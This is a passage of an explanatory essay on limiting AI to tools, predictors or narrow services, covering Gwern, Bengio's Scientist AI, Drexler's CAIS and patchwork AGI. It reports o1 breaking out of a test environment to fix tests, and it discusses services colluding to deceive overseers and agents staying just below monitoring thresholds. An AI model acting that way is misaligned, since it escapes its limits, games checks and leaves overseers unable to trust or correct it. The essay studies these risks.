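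### Why tools might not stay tools

Gwern argues that even if tools work as Karnofsky hoped, agents are likely to displace them because agents earn more and become more intelligent.

The economic argument against limiting AI to advice relies on Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If a trading program takes ten seconds to find a deal and a person takes ten seconds to approve it, making the program 100 times faster cuts the total from 20 seconds to 10.1. No further improvement to the program can bring the total below 10. Since nearly all the remaining time is human review, the company's best investment is to remove the reviewer. Users also often want the action itself, as when they ask for directions in order to get somewhere.

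Removing the person can improve quality too. In advanced chess, people play with the help of computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The example is less helpful where people disagree about what counts as success. Someone who reviews a flood plan checks the engineering but also decides whether the city should protect the harbour or the poorest district, and that decision is still necessary when an AI gets better at planning.

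Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from the observation that learners learn faster when they can choose what to look at. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 concentrations at which a compound becomes toxic. Testing them in ascending order could take 1,000 tests. Ten are enough if the chemist uses each result to choose the next test, halving the remaining range each time. Gwern finds similar choices throughout AI. A network can select which parts of an input to process and how long to compute. A training program can select which examples to learn from, and another program can select the network's design. Agents can also run experiments.

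He adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, in which case it performs like a tool, and it can do better whenever other actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain from acting. It also compares only the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and does not show whether the difference is large or whether real training would produce either one.

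Much of what Gwern counts as action carries little of the danger that makes people want tools. A network that chooses to spend longer on the third paragraph of a document affects nothing outside the computer, and neither does a program that picks its own training examples from a fixed library. Experiments and purchases do have outside effects. Gwern thinks there is no firm boundary, because advice also changes the world. For example, navigation apps send thousands of drivers down the same side streets, which alters the traffic they are predicting. This is a problem for a tool's forecasts, but it does not mean that the app needs to control the traffic lights.

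A tool might even recommend that its owner let it act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan uses all the resources the owner has, including the AI. If asked how to run a vaccination campaign at the lowest cost, a tool may correctly answer that the cheapest plan is to let it manage the deliveries. It could reach this conclusion without wanting power. The owner could exclude such plans, but the campaign would then cost more.

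The spread of language-model agents since these essays strongly supports the economic argument. In 2020, somebody connected one of OpenAI's models to a command line within weeks of its release, and AI companies now train models to use tools and complete tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, observes that laboratories build agents because customers want them. Karnofsky was right that the same software can often run as either a tool or an agent, but this made agents easier to create.

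The evidence for the argument about intelligence is more mixed. A model that can run code will avoid many arithmetic mistakes, and one that can search the web can find more recent facts. But these agents start from models that acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text. One reply to Gwern is therefore that prediction supplies most of the intelligence and agent training directs it. Companies have built successful agents on top of predictors, but we cannot infer from this how capable a predictor could become on its own.

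The website argues that AIs become more driven as they learn to be more effective, and cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 was working on a task and had the means to act, so the example does not show that prediction turns into agency by itself. The harder case is a model that has only learned to predict text. Gwern at first thought the idea that such a model could behave like an agent was mostly theoretical, but changed his mind when he saw how well GPT-3 could play the part of one. People who write text have goals, so a model that imitates their writing also learns to continue text in a goal-directed way. A safe predictor may therefore need different training as well as restricted outputs.

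### Scientist AI

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is trying to develop such training. His non-profit organisation, LawZero, is developing a system that the University of Sydney's *Is it possible to build an honest AI* (2025) quotes him describing as "honest and not deceptive".

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want to limit the first two and increase the third as far as possible. Scientist AI could in principle understand every subject better than people do, so it is not a narrow system, but it must have no preference about how the world should go.

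When Bengio and his colleagues proposed the design in 2025, they suggested using it to speed up scientific research, to act as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems are about to do, and to help researchers find out how to build superintelligence safely. The last use means the design could be a step toward superintelligence as well as an alternative to today's agents.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts Scientist AI with current assistants. Companies train assistants to please users, and so to produce answers that have a certain effect on people. One result is sycophancy, where the assistant flatters the user or agrees with a mistake. The concern is that this training, on top of imitating human writing, may produce goals that nobody specified. Removing the assistant's access to the internet would not remove this "implicit agency".

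### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The design's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Before training, a process called contextualization rewrites each record in the data as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations cover direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular person or organisation made a claim at a particular time.

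Suppose a shop's website claims that its tea cures arthritis. An ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences in similar contexts. The Predictor's data would contain the statement that this shop made this claim in 2024, which is true whether or not the tea works. To explain the record, the system must also consider "the tea cures arthritis" as a separate statement whose truth nobody has observed. Users who want to know whether the tea works ask about that second statement. The Predictor handles expressions of goals the same way. It treats a character's plea not to be switched off as evidence about the author and the story, and there is no reason for it to continue in the character's voice.

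The ideal answer is a Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating an initial belief (the prior) on the data. Say the prior probability that the tea works is 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9. A clinical trial then gives a result that is four times as likely if the tea works as if it doesn't. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. Ten more advertisements don't change this probability if the shop would have published them whether or not the tea works. Calculating the posterior exactly for every statement about the world is impossible, so the Predictor approximates it. "Honest" here means that the answer follows from the prior and the data without regard to the answer's effects, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

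A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that might bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is. This produces a record of the reasoning that people can inspect. It also allows slower, step-by-step thinking, which a single pass through a network does not provide.

### No reward for consequences

Consequence invariance requires that training not favour a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Suppose two versions of a Predictor forecast whether a bank will fail. The first gives a probability of 90%, customers read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The second gives 5%, customers stay calm, and the bank survives. Both forecasts look accurate afterwards. If developers reward accuracy measured after forecasts are published, they may select systems that make the world easier to predict.

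Bengio and colleagues avoid this by training on a fixed set of data. The Predictor may learn to forecast the effects of publishing an answer, but those effects cannot feed back into the same training run. Developers can add later observations to a larger dataset for a future run, as ordinary records, but they must not choose between versions by how well they performed after release. A company would find this rule awkward because it would normally keep the version its customers liked.

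The formal definition requires a symmetry in training, which must treat a Predictor the same as the counterpart produced by swapping futures that share the same past and are equally likely under the prior. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and published forecasts influence its direction. A Predictor could try to steer the marker to +5 from wherever it is, but it cannot do this if it respects the mirror symmetry, because any pull towards +5 on one side must match an equal pull towards −5 on the other.

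The symmetry does not stop a Predictor from steering the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. More generally, the symmetry protects against a harmful future only if there are equally likely alternatives to swap it with, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how often such alternatives exist. They also apply the requirement to the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary errors.

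The bank example also raises a question that a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* had already asked about the pseudocode: does `prediction_function` forecast what happens if people take an action, or what happens if the computer recommends it? Scientist AI treats publishing an answer as an event with its own effects, so the Predictor can estimate what would happen after each possible forecast. For the bank, forecasts of 90% and 5% may each be correct if published. The scaffold, which is ordinary software around the Predictor, then has to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit.

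### The guardrail

The scaffold also includes a guardrail that can block an answer. Designers specify a harmful event, *H*. The Predictor estimates the probability of *H* if the system releases the answer and the probability if it doesn't. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H* by at least a set threshold.

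In the example of the patient who asked about his disease, *H* could be that he comes to serious harm within a month. The Predictor might estimate the probability of *H* at 2% if the system gives no answer and 30% if it bluntly tells him he will die. The log-odds rise from about −3.9 to −0.8, an increase of about 3. This exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the guardrail blocks the answer even if the forecast of death is accurate. The design thus deals with the flaw in a tool designed only for accuracy.

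Checking answers one at a time may not be enough. If a hundred answers each add 0.1 to the log-odds of a harm and the effects are additive, the total increase of 10 raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole period of use. They assume that even the ideal posterior, with the guardrail in place, would stay within this limit. Developers would have to establish this for the particular harm and setting.

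### The safety bound

The guardrail depends on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that consistently underestimates harm can get past it. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a system:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Probability of a dangerous Predictor | The chance, at a given step of training, that the current Predictor is dangerous. It reflects random features of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data |
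| Dangerous Predictor | A Predictor whose answers, even behind the guardrail, raise the log-odds of *H* above the overall limit, compared with a system that never answers. The ideal posterior is the judge of the increase |
| Loss band | A group of Predictors with nearly the same training loss, meaning that they are about equally far from the ideal answers |
| *R* | The largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training |
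| *C* | The largest factor by which training increases that share within a band |

Within each band, the share of Predictors that are dangerous is at most *R* before training, and training multiplies that share by at most *C*. Every Predictor belongs to some band, so the overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, that limit is one in a million. With the same *R* and a *C* of 100 million, the limit is 10%, which is too high to be reassuring.

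LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the paper as a formal safety case. The formal step is sound, but the safety case depends almost entirely on *C* and *R* being small. Bengio and colleagues support this with arguments they have not yet proved, and they concede that nobody can calculate either quantity directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. To harm 100 healthy users over 100 critical messages each, the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 messages in the same direction. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all of them would be 10^−20,000. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

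The estimate depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. A single mistaken belief, such as that encouraging users to rely on the chatbot is harmless, could lead a Predictor to make all 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors held that belief, the relevant probability would be 1%. The paper allows for this problem, noting that dangerous Predictors become less rare if the errors that matter lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises. According to the paper, a mistake on this scale should also conflict with other things the Predictor knows. That may often be true, but people have held consistent and mistaken views about what is harmful for long periods.

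The argument that *C* is small relies on consequence invariance. Training contains no signal that rewards harm, so it should concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident. Such an accident could happen because training tends to favour patterns that are easy for a network to represent, and "this kind of message is harmless" may be easier to represent than the truth. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing Predictors with similar losses and testing whether information available to the training program, such as the slope of the loss, predicts which ones are dangerous. If it does, *C* may be large.

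No one has yet tested any of this on a trained Scientist AI. The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm and reports no experiments. It proposes that researchers search for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it. A less expensive experiment would be to train an existing language model further on contextualized data. The results would be only indirect evidence, because the actual Predictor is not supposed to start from such a model.

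### Objections and limits

The theorem covers one source of danger, a Predictor that develops goals of its own. It does not cover misuse of an honest Predictor, ordinary mistakes from too little data or computing power, deliberately misleading inputs, or interactions among Predictors. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior, which reflects only what is in the data. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is toxic, a system that recommends it can count as safe even if the chemical poisons people.

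An older objection is that accuracy is itself a goal. Omohundro's reasoning suggests that a system trained to predict well would seek more computing power or try to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues answer that training rewards agreement with a fixed target, and that the Predictor gets no reward for gaining resources after release. This removes the incentive from the training process, but the trained network might still contain something that pursues goals. For that possibility, they rely on the argument that harmful coordination is rare.

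The Predictor's statements may also not reveal what the network has learned. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano and two colleagues described in 2021. Scientist AI must state its intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, and the training loss penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because a network may hold information that it cannot express in words.

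Contextualization faces a similar doubt, because most text outside mathematics and science consists of claims. The Predictor might never learn what "the tea cures arthritis" means as a fact, and might treat it as another way of saying that people believe it. The reply is that the Explainer must include the truth of each claim among its possible explanations, and that a single fact can explain many independent records. If the tea works, that would explain trial results, doctors' reports and patients' letters together. This is plausible where measurements exist, but there may be none for moral questions, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that the system will converge on moral truth.

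The objection closest to Gwern's is that a useful AI has to search, experiment and act. Bengio and colleagues would assign these activities to the scaffold, which could query databases or even consult an untrusted agent and check its proposals with the guardrail. They acknowledge that the whole system may then be an agent, even though the Predictor is not, and that its safety needs a separate argument. Because the guardrail is software, the system would avoid the delay of human approval. But the guardrail would sometimes block profitable actions, and the system's owner could allow more of them by raising a single threshold.

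## Arguments about general capability built from many specialised services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed dividing intelligence among many systems, whereas Karnofsky and Bengio wanted to limit what a single, broadly intelligent system does with its intelligence. Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pictured a growing collection of AI services, each performing one kind of task for a client. One might translate, another design aircraft and another look for security holes in software. Together they would eventually cover everything people can do, at or above the human level. He called this comprehensive AI services (CAIS) and wrote that "comprehensive" here is effectively equivalent to "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

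Drexler wanted to avoid what he called an AGI agent, a single self-modifying system that pursues goals in the world. He was not proposing weaker AI, because his limits apply to each service and not to the collection as a whole.

### Services that build services

No fixed set of services would be general, because a client could always ask for something that none of them does. Drexler therefore counts developing new services as a service too. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he points out that a program can produce a capability without acquiring it, as when a training program produces a strong Go player but cannot play Go itself.

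A system can be competent without continuing to learn, though this seems odd because people do both. Drexler imagines an expert who takes a drug that blocks the formation of long-term memories. The expert can still solve hard problems, and nobody would call them unintelligent. Most released AI systems similarly perform tasks without learning from them, and Drexler sees advantages in keeping them that way. Developers can collect experience from every copy, train an improved version centrally and test it before release. If 10,000 self-driving cars each drive for an hour, developers get 10,000 hours of experience, which a single car would need more than a year of nonstop driving to collect.

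He applies the same idea to AI research, with a short argument:

1. Suppose that advances in AI let people automate all human tasks, a piece at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore let people automate those parts too.

The first step assumes most of what a sceptic would dispute, and the argument does not establish a pace or order. In 2019, Drexler could point to programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, but people still had to define what the programs searched through. He expected human insight to remain necessary for some time.

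Partial automation can still have a large effect. If machines do a share *a* of a fixed amount of research, each hour of human work yields 1/(1 − *a*) times as much progress, or 10 times as much at 90% and 100 times as much at 99%. Whether research also goes faster depends on how quickly the machines work and how many people stay. Drexler considered such automation the most direct route to Good's intelligence explosion. He argued that a single agent containing a whole research programme would be harder to build and would have no advantage. On his account, the shared stock of methods, tools and components improves, and no system has to improve itself.

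### Building a translation service

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to translate discharge instructions from English into Tigrinya. The kinds of development service that Drexler lists might split the work as follows.

| Service | Its task | What it optimises | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request interpreter | Asks questions and writes a specification | Agreement between the specification and the hospitals' answers | Which documents to include and which errors are unacceptable |
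| Designer | Proposes network designs | Accuracy for a given amount of computing | The budget |
| Trainer | Adjusts the network's weights | Agreement with human translations | Which translations to use as examples |
| Critic | Looks for mistranslated doses and warnings | Number of serious errors found | Whether the translator is good enough to release |
| Translator | Turns English text into Tigrinya | Quality and low running cost | Whether to use a given translation |
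| Monitor | Collects corrections from all the hospitals | Early detection of falling quality | When to replace the translator |

None of these services has the patients' health as its goal. The hospitals account for health through their decisions and through the errors they tell the critic to look for. Drexler expects people to do less technical work over time and more describing and judging.

If the hospitals later want Somali too, they can reuse most of the services. If the designer finds a network layout that needs half as many example sentences, engineers can use it in speech recognition and perhaps in the next designer. AI has then helped to improve AI, although the Tigrinya translator has not changed since its release.

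A service that is "narrow" in Drexler's sense may still encode a great deal of knowledge. He chose translation as an example because translating well requires knowledge of subjects as varied as medicine, sport and history, but the only task is to turn one piece of text into another. Google had trained a single network on 12 language pairs, and it performed nearly as well as the best networks trained on one pair each. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the network regardless of language, which suggests that it represented meaning and not just vocabulary.

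He would supervise basic research much less closely than applications. New algorithms do not affect the world directly, so he thought research on them could be fast and largely automatic. Applications need human guidance to be useful. But a hidden flaw in a popular training method would reach every service that engineers build with it, and the hospitals' tests might be the first chance to catch the flaw.

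### Why services might be safer

Omohundro expected even a chess-playing robot to seek more computing power. Drexler replies that a system would have this motive only if it had a goal that extended beyond its current task. The task of translating a text into Tigrinya, for example, ends when the translation is produced, and a translation system that developers score on quality and running cost gains nothing by acquiring more computers.

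He adds that strong optimisation can restrict what a system is able to do. Engineers who optimise a car for racing end up with one that cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, developers who penalise wasted computation should end up with a translator that cannot plan a route, because abilities unrelated to translation use computation without improving the output.

Developers can also impose limits from outside, without understanding a network's internal workings. They can restrict the information that a service receives, erase its memory between tasks and record which other services it calls. For example, a program that organises food production would be expected to call a delivery service, but a call to a service that helps synthesise nerve poisons could trigger a warning.

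Services can also check one another, with some proposing plans and others looking for faults. Drexler rejects the common assumption that a group of highly capable systems would in effect be one agent. Suppose three services rank three plans, from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each service is consistent, yet a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The group's preferences are circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller, so no utility function describes its choices. The example proves only that a group *need not* act as a single agent, and a group with a coordinator or a common objective still might.

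Drexler granted that self-improving agents remain possible. Services that can build any kind of AI can also build dangerous agents, so his proposal would make AGI agents easier to create. He expected somebody to create one unless others prevented it, but he hoped that people would by then have powerful services for detecting and containing such agents. He saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. He also worried about criminals, addictive products and services whose interactions unexpectedly produce agent-like behaviour.

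That hope depends on which services are developed first. Finding a weakness in a power station's software takes mainly technical skill, while judging whether a government's plan is acceptable to the people it affects takes a broad understanding of human life. If technical services are easier to build, harmful services may be developed before many of the protective ones.

### Can assembled services compete with one system?

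The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler and responded in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He thought AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he saw a dilemma in relying on them, because powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

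Ngo argued that many tasks do not divide neatly into services. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on broad background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay. A unified system may well have parts too, but he expected training to find better parts and connections than people could specify. If developers let training decide, they no longer know what each part does, and calling the parts services is like calling each lobe of the human brain a service.

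Drexler allows for opaque networks trained end to end, as long as each performs a bounded task. So the disagreement is about how much of the work a single component has to do. If a component does an entire translation, hospitals can still test the result, but they cannot do the same kind of testing on a component that manages a whole hospital.

Ngo also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so developers would find it more efficient to build those faculties once. The later history of AI supports this argument. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. Suppose training such a model takes 100 units of resources and adapting it takes 1 unit per task, while building separate specialists takes 10 units per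 task. The general model then takes fewer resources overall if there are at least twelve tasks. One participant in a discussion of the same essay concluded that AI was moving towards one unified system, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's writing would have suggested.

The racing-car argument is weaker if the hospitals adapt a foundation model. Their translator may then also be able to write programs and plan routes, even though its job is only to translate, because removing those abilities would take more work than leaving them in. The hospitals would have to rely on restricting its access to other systems. Drexler's separation of learning from use has held up better, since most products still run on fixed weights that developers update centrally.

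The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic in his *Book Review* (2019). He observed that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but that engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately and might do the same with intelligence. He went further than Drexler by suggesting that nobody would choose to automate all of AI research, whereas Drexler considers complete automation the natural endpoint.

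Alexander still had doubts. An AI planning a defence against nuclear attack would have few past examples to learn from, so it would need something like common sense. Drexler agrees that such tasks may require new designs that reason across many fields and learn as they go, but he denies that these designs must be agents. Alexander wondered whether agents might be easier to produce, for instance by training AI in simulated worlds. He also wondered whether Gwern was right that intelligence eventually needs the freedom to choose what to examine. Alexander expected pressure to build agents if they are more effective than services, and he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

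Drexler answers that services can do the same work, including work that calls for agents with limited tasks. He also expects people to keep control of strategy, because strategic decisions have high stakes and rarely depend on split-second timing, and people can evaluate the advice they get. Ngo was less confident. He argued that a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice, and that it might then join its AI services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

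### AGI as a network of agents

A company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues apply this observation to AI in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of AGI. They trace the idea partly to Drexler but are more concerned with networks that nobody designed as a whole.

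One example is a financial report produced by four agents. Agent A divides up the work and asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. The example assumes that none of the four could have produced the report alone. However, a single general-purpose model with a web browser and permission to run code can attempt the whole job, so the example is a useful illustration of how a network operates but weak evidence that one is needed.

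The Google DeepMind researchers expect networks of agents mainly because of cost. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough. Foundation models save money on training, but a small specialised model may still be cheaper to run. Common protocols, which let agents find and use one another's skills, reduce the cost of connecting them. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general capability will come later.

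The change could also be sudden. If a network already contains agents with most of the necessary skills but assigns tasks badly, a better coordinating program could greatly increase what the network can do without improving any individual agent. Agents might also manage without a central coordinator by buying skills from one another.

Standard tests could miss general capability in a network of agents because they examine one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and looking for stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information. They would call a network a patchwork AGI if, across a wide enough range of fields, it routinely solved problems that none of its members could solve. A network that included people might still qualify in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the objectives and gave the people only narrow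 jobs.

The hypothesis describes a possible future network, and the paper reports no experiment that produced one. The hypothesis also relies on the weaknesses of individual agents, which are changing quickly. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that one model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. If single systems keep improving at this rate, one might reach AGI before any network does.

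Tomašev and colleagues think that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because supervisors can see messages and payments more easily than they can interpret a neural network. They propose a controlled market in which every agent has a verified owner, sensitive requests pass through monitored gateways, and automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop activity when it changes abruptly. They recognise that such a market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and that each connection is a possible route for harm. Human reviewers could not keep up with millions of transactions, and agents that could detect a threshold might learn to stay just below it.

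### Collusion and failures that nobody intends

Services that are supposed to check one another might cooperate to deceive people instead. Drexler thinks designers can prevent this by using many different services, giving some of them opposing tasks, and limiting the information they have about one another. A critic that sees one document, reports its faults and then has its memory erased has little opportunity to bargain with the system it is checking. A single honest critic is also enough to stop collusion that requires every critic to take part.

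The critics must differ from one another. Suppose a misleading answer has a 50% chance of getting past any one critic. Ten critics with independent weaknesses would all miss it about once in 1,000 times, but ten copies of the same critic would miss it half the time, because they would all make the same mistake. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents built from one base model may coordinate especially well, since their aims are less likely to conflict. Their similarity also makes them poor checks on one another, and foundation models make such similarity common.

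Agents can also collude without secret messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. This fits Drexler's analysis, in which repeated decisions and actions that everyone can observe are among the conditions that favour collusion. The hospitals can keep their critics out of such conditions, but trading agents routinely work in them. Tomašev and colleagues propose searching transaction records for suspicious patterns and making agents deposit money that they lose if an independent overseer finds misconduct.

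A group can also cause harm without collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default", and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies the same gap between verifying each agent and assuring the whole system. Suppose one hospital service shortens discharge instructions by removing a warning that also appears on the medicine's label, while another shortens the label by removing warnings that appear in the instructions. Each service passes its own test because the warning is still in the other document when it checks. If both run at the same time, they remove both copies and the patient goes home without the warning.

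### General capability without a general part

Drexler argues that narrow systems can together provide general capability without any of them becoming general. A collection might include services for law, chemistry, programming and many other fields, along with services that build new ones on request. A client could bring it almost any intellectual task, even though no service tested separately would qualify as AGI. Whether the collection is AGI depends on whether it counts as one system, but its effects on jobs, research and security would be much the same either way.

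The coordinator would be the hardest part to keep narrow. It would have to understand requests from any field, choose the right services and notice when their results do not fit together. Ngo expected this to require a broad understanding of the world and long-term planning, so the coordinator might become the kind of agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Drexler would divide coordination into services as well, with one matching requests to suppliers and another checking the results.

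A policy that allows narrow systems but forbids AGI would have to consider how systems are connected as well as what each can do. A protein predictor, a translator and a route planner running on separate computers can do only their own tasks. If a coordinator can use all three and commission a fourth when it needs one, together they begin to form an open-ended system. A rule based only on the abilities of the three original models would treat both arrangements alike.

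## What narrow AI projects passed on to general ones

People who build general-purpose models may extend the system from an earlier narrow project, reuse the project's method, benefit from the computers and funding it attracted, or get nothing from it. The history of AI has examples of most of these outcomes.

### The first-step fallacy

The best-known argument that narrow successes do not lead to general AI began with machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist, organised the first international conference on the subject in 1952. By 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not come in the foreseeable future.

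Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, described a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out. A program that took "inkstand" as a sign of a writing pen would interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but misread "The inkstand was in the pen". To do better, the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" and the ability to draw inferences from it, an idea he called "utterly chimerical".

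Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success misleads people. A Russian sentence of 20 words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles all but four of the words and leaves three readings for each, only 3^4 = 81 renderings remain, so the job looks nearly finished. But he expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to remain permanently impossible.

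Bar-Hillel later extended this reasoning to AI as a whole and called the mistake the fallacy of the first step. As Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts, he argued that the step from doing something badly to doing it well is usually much larger than the step from not doing it at all to doing it badly. His example was a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well. In 1967, he heard that a program at MIT played like a talented human and admitted that he had been wrong. He then went to MIT to play against it. The program followed the standard openings until Bar-Hillel deliberately played a tenth move that no expert would recommend. The program then calculated for a minute and a half and blundered.

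The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the argument. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said that AI researchers' claims of progress were like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes both brothers in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists four common fallacies about AI, and the first is that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3, each of which people called a step towards something much larger. She thinks the obstacle between such systems and general intelligence is common sense, which includes basic knowledge of objects, space and causes, and the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations.

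The argument contains two claims, one about measuring progress towards AGI and one about contributing to it, and one could be true without the other. On measurement, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the usual picture as a ranking in which narrow systems stand below people and AGI stands roughly level with them. If no such ranking exists, a higher score at chess does not show how close AGI is. On contribution, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises the fallacy in Mitchell's talk as the idea that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards general AI. But chess research could produce a method that the builders of AGI need even if it is useless as a measure of progress. Whether limited AI is a real alternative to AGI depends mainly on contribution, which can be assessed only by looking at what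 later researchers reused.

### Knowledge written by hand

Early machine translation passed on very little to the rest of AI, and its main effect was to make funding harder to get. According to Asia Times, an early demonstration used favourably chosen Russian sentences and raised expectations that the technology could not meet. About a decade later, the ALPAC report, a review of the field for the US government, led to drastic cuts in funding for machine translation and for AI in general. Work on rule-based translation advanced linguistic theory but did not produce viable systems.

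Expert systems, which became popular in industry in the early 1980s, had a similar history. Engineers interviewed a specialist and wrote down rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". A program then applied the rules to each case. Engineers could reuse the program in another field, but they had to write new rules, which was most of the work. Expert systems also often failed in unfamiliar situations. Mitchell explains that the specialists relied on common sense without realizing it, so nobody had written it down.

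Funding did spread to broader forms of AI, at least for a time. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative both invested heavily in them during the same boom. Their systems could not generalise either, and enthusiasm collapsed in the late 1980s. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

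Deep Blue, which defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also depended on human knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how such programs work, using the later champion program Stockfish as their main example. Experts choose features of a position *s*, such as the value of the remaining pieces, the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns. Each feature φ*ᵢ*(*s*) gets a weight *wᵢ*, and the program adds them up:

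*v*(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*) + …

If an extra rook adds 5 points and an exposed king subtracts 1.5, a position with both scores 3.5. The program looks several moves ahead and uses this formula to score the positions it reaches. To save time, it skips moves that cannot affect its choice. For example, if it has already found a move that guarantees a draw, and then finds that another move lets the opponent win its queen for nothing, it can usually drop that other move without examining the opponent's remaining replies.

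The techniques of looking ahead and skipping irrelevant moves work in many games, and the best programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, used a similar search. But their builders had to supply new features and many new shortcuts. Silver and colleagues conclude that applying such systems to other problems would take a great deal of human effort. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that chess lost much of its importance in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue won. That reaction fits Mitchell's view, since the victory had shown that a machine could play superb chess without much else that people associate with intelligence.

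### From AlphaGo to MuZero

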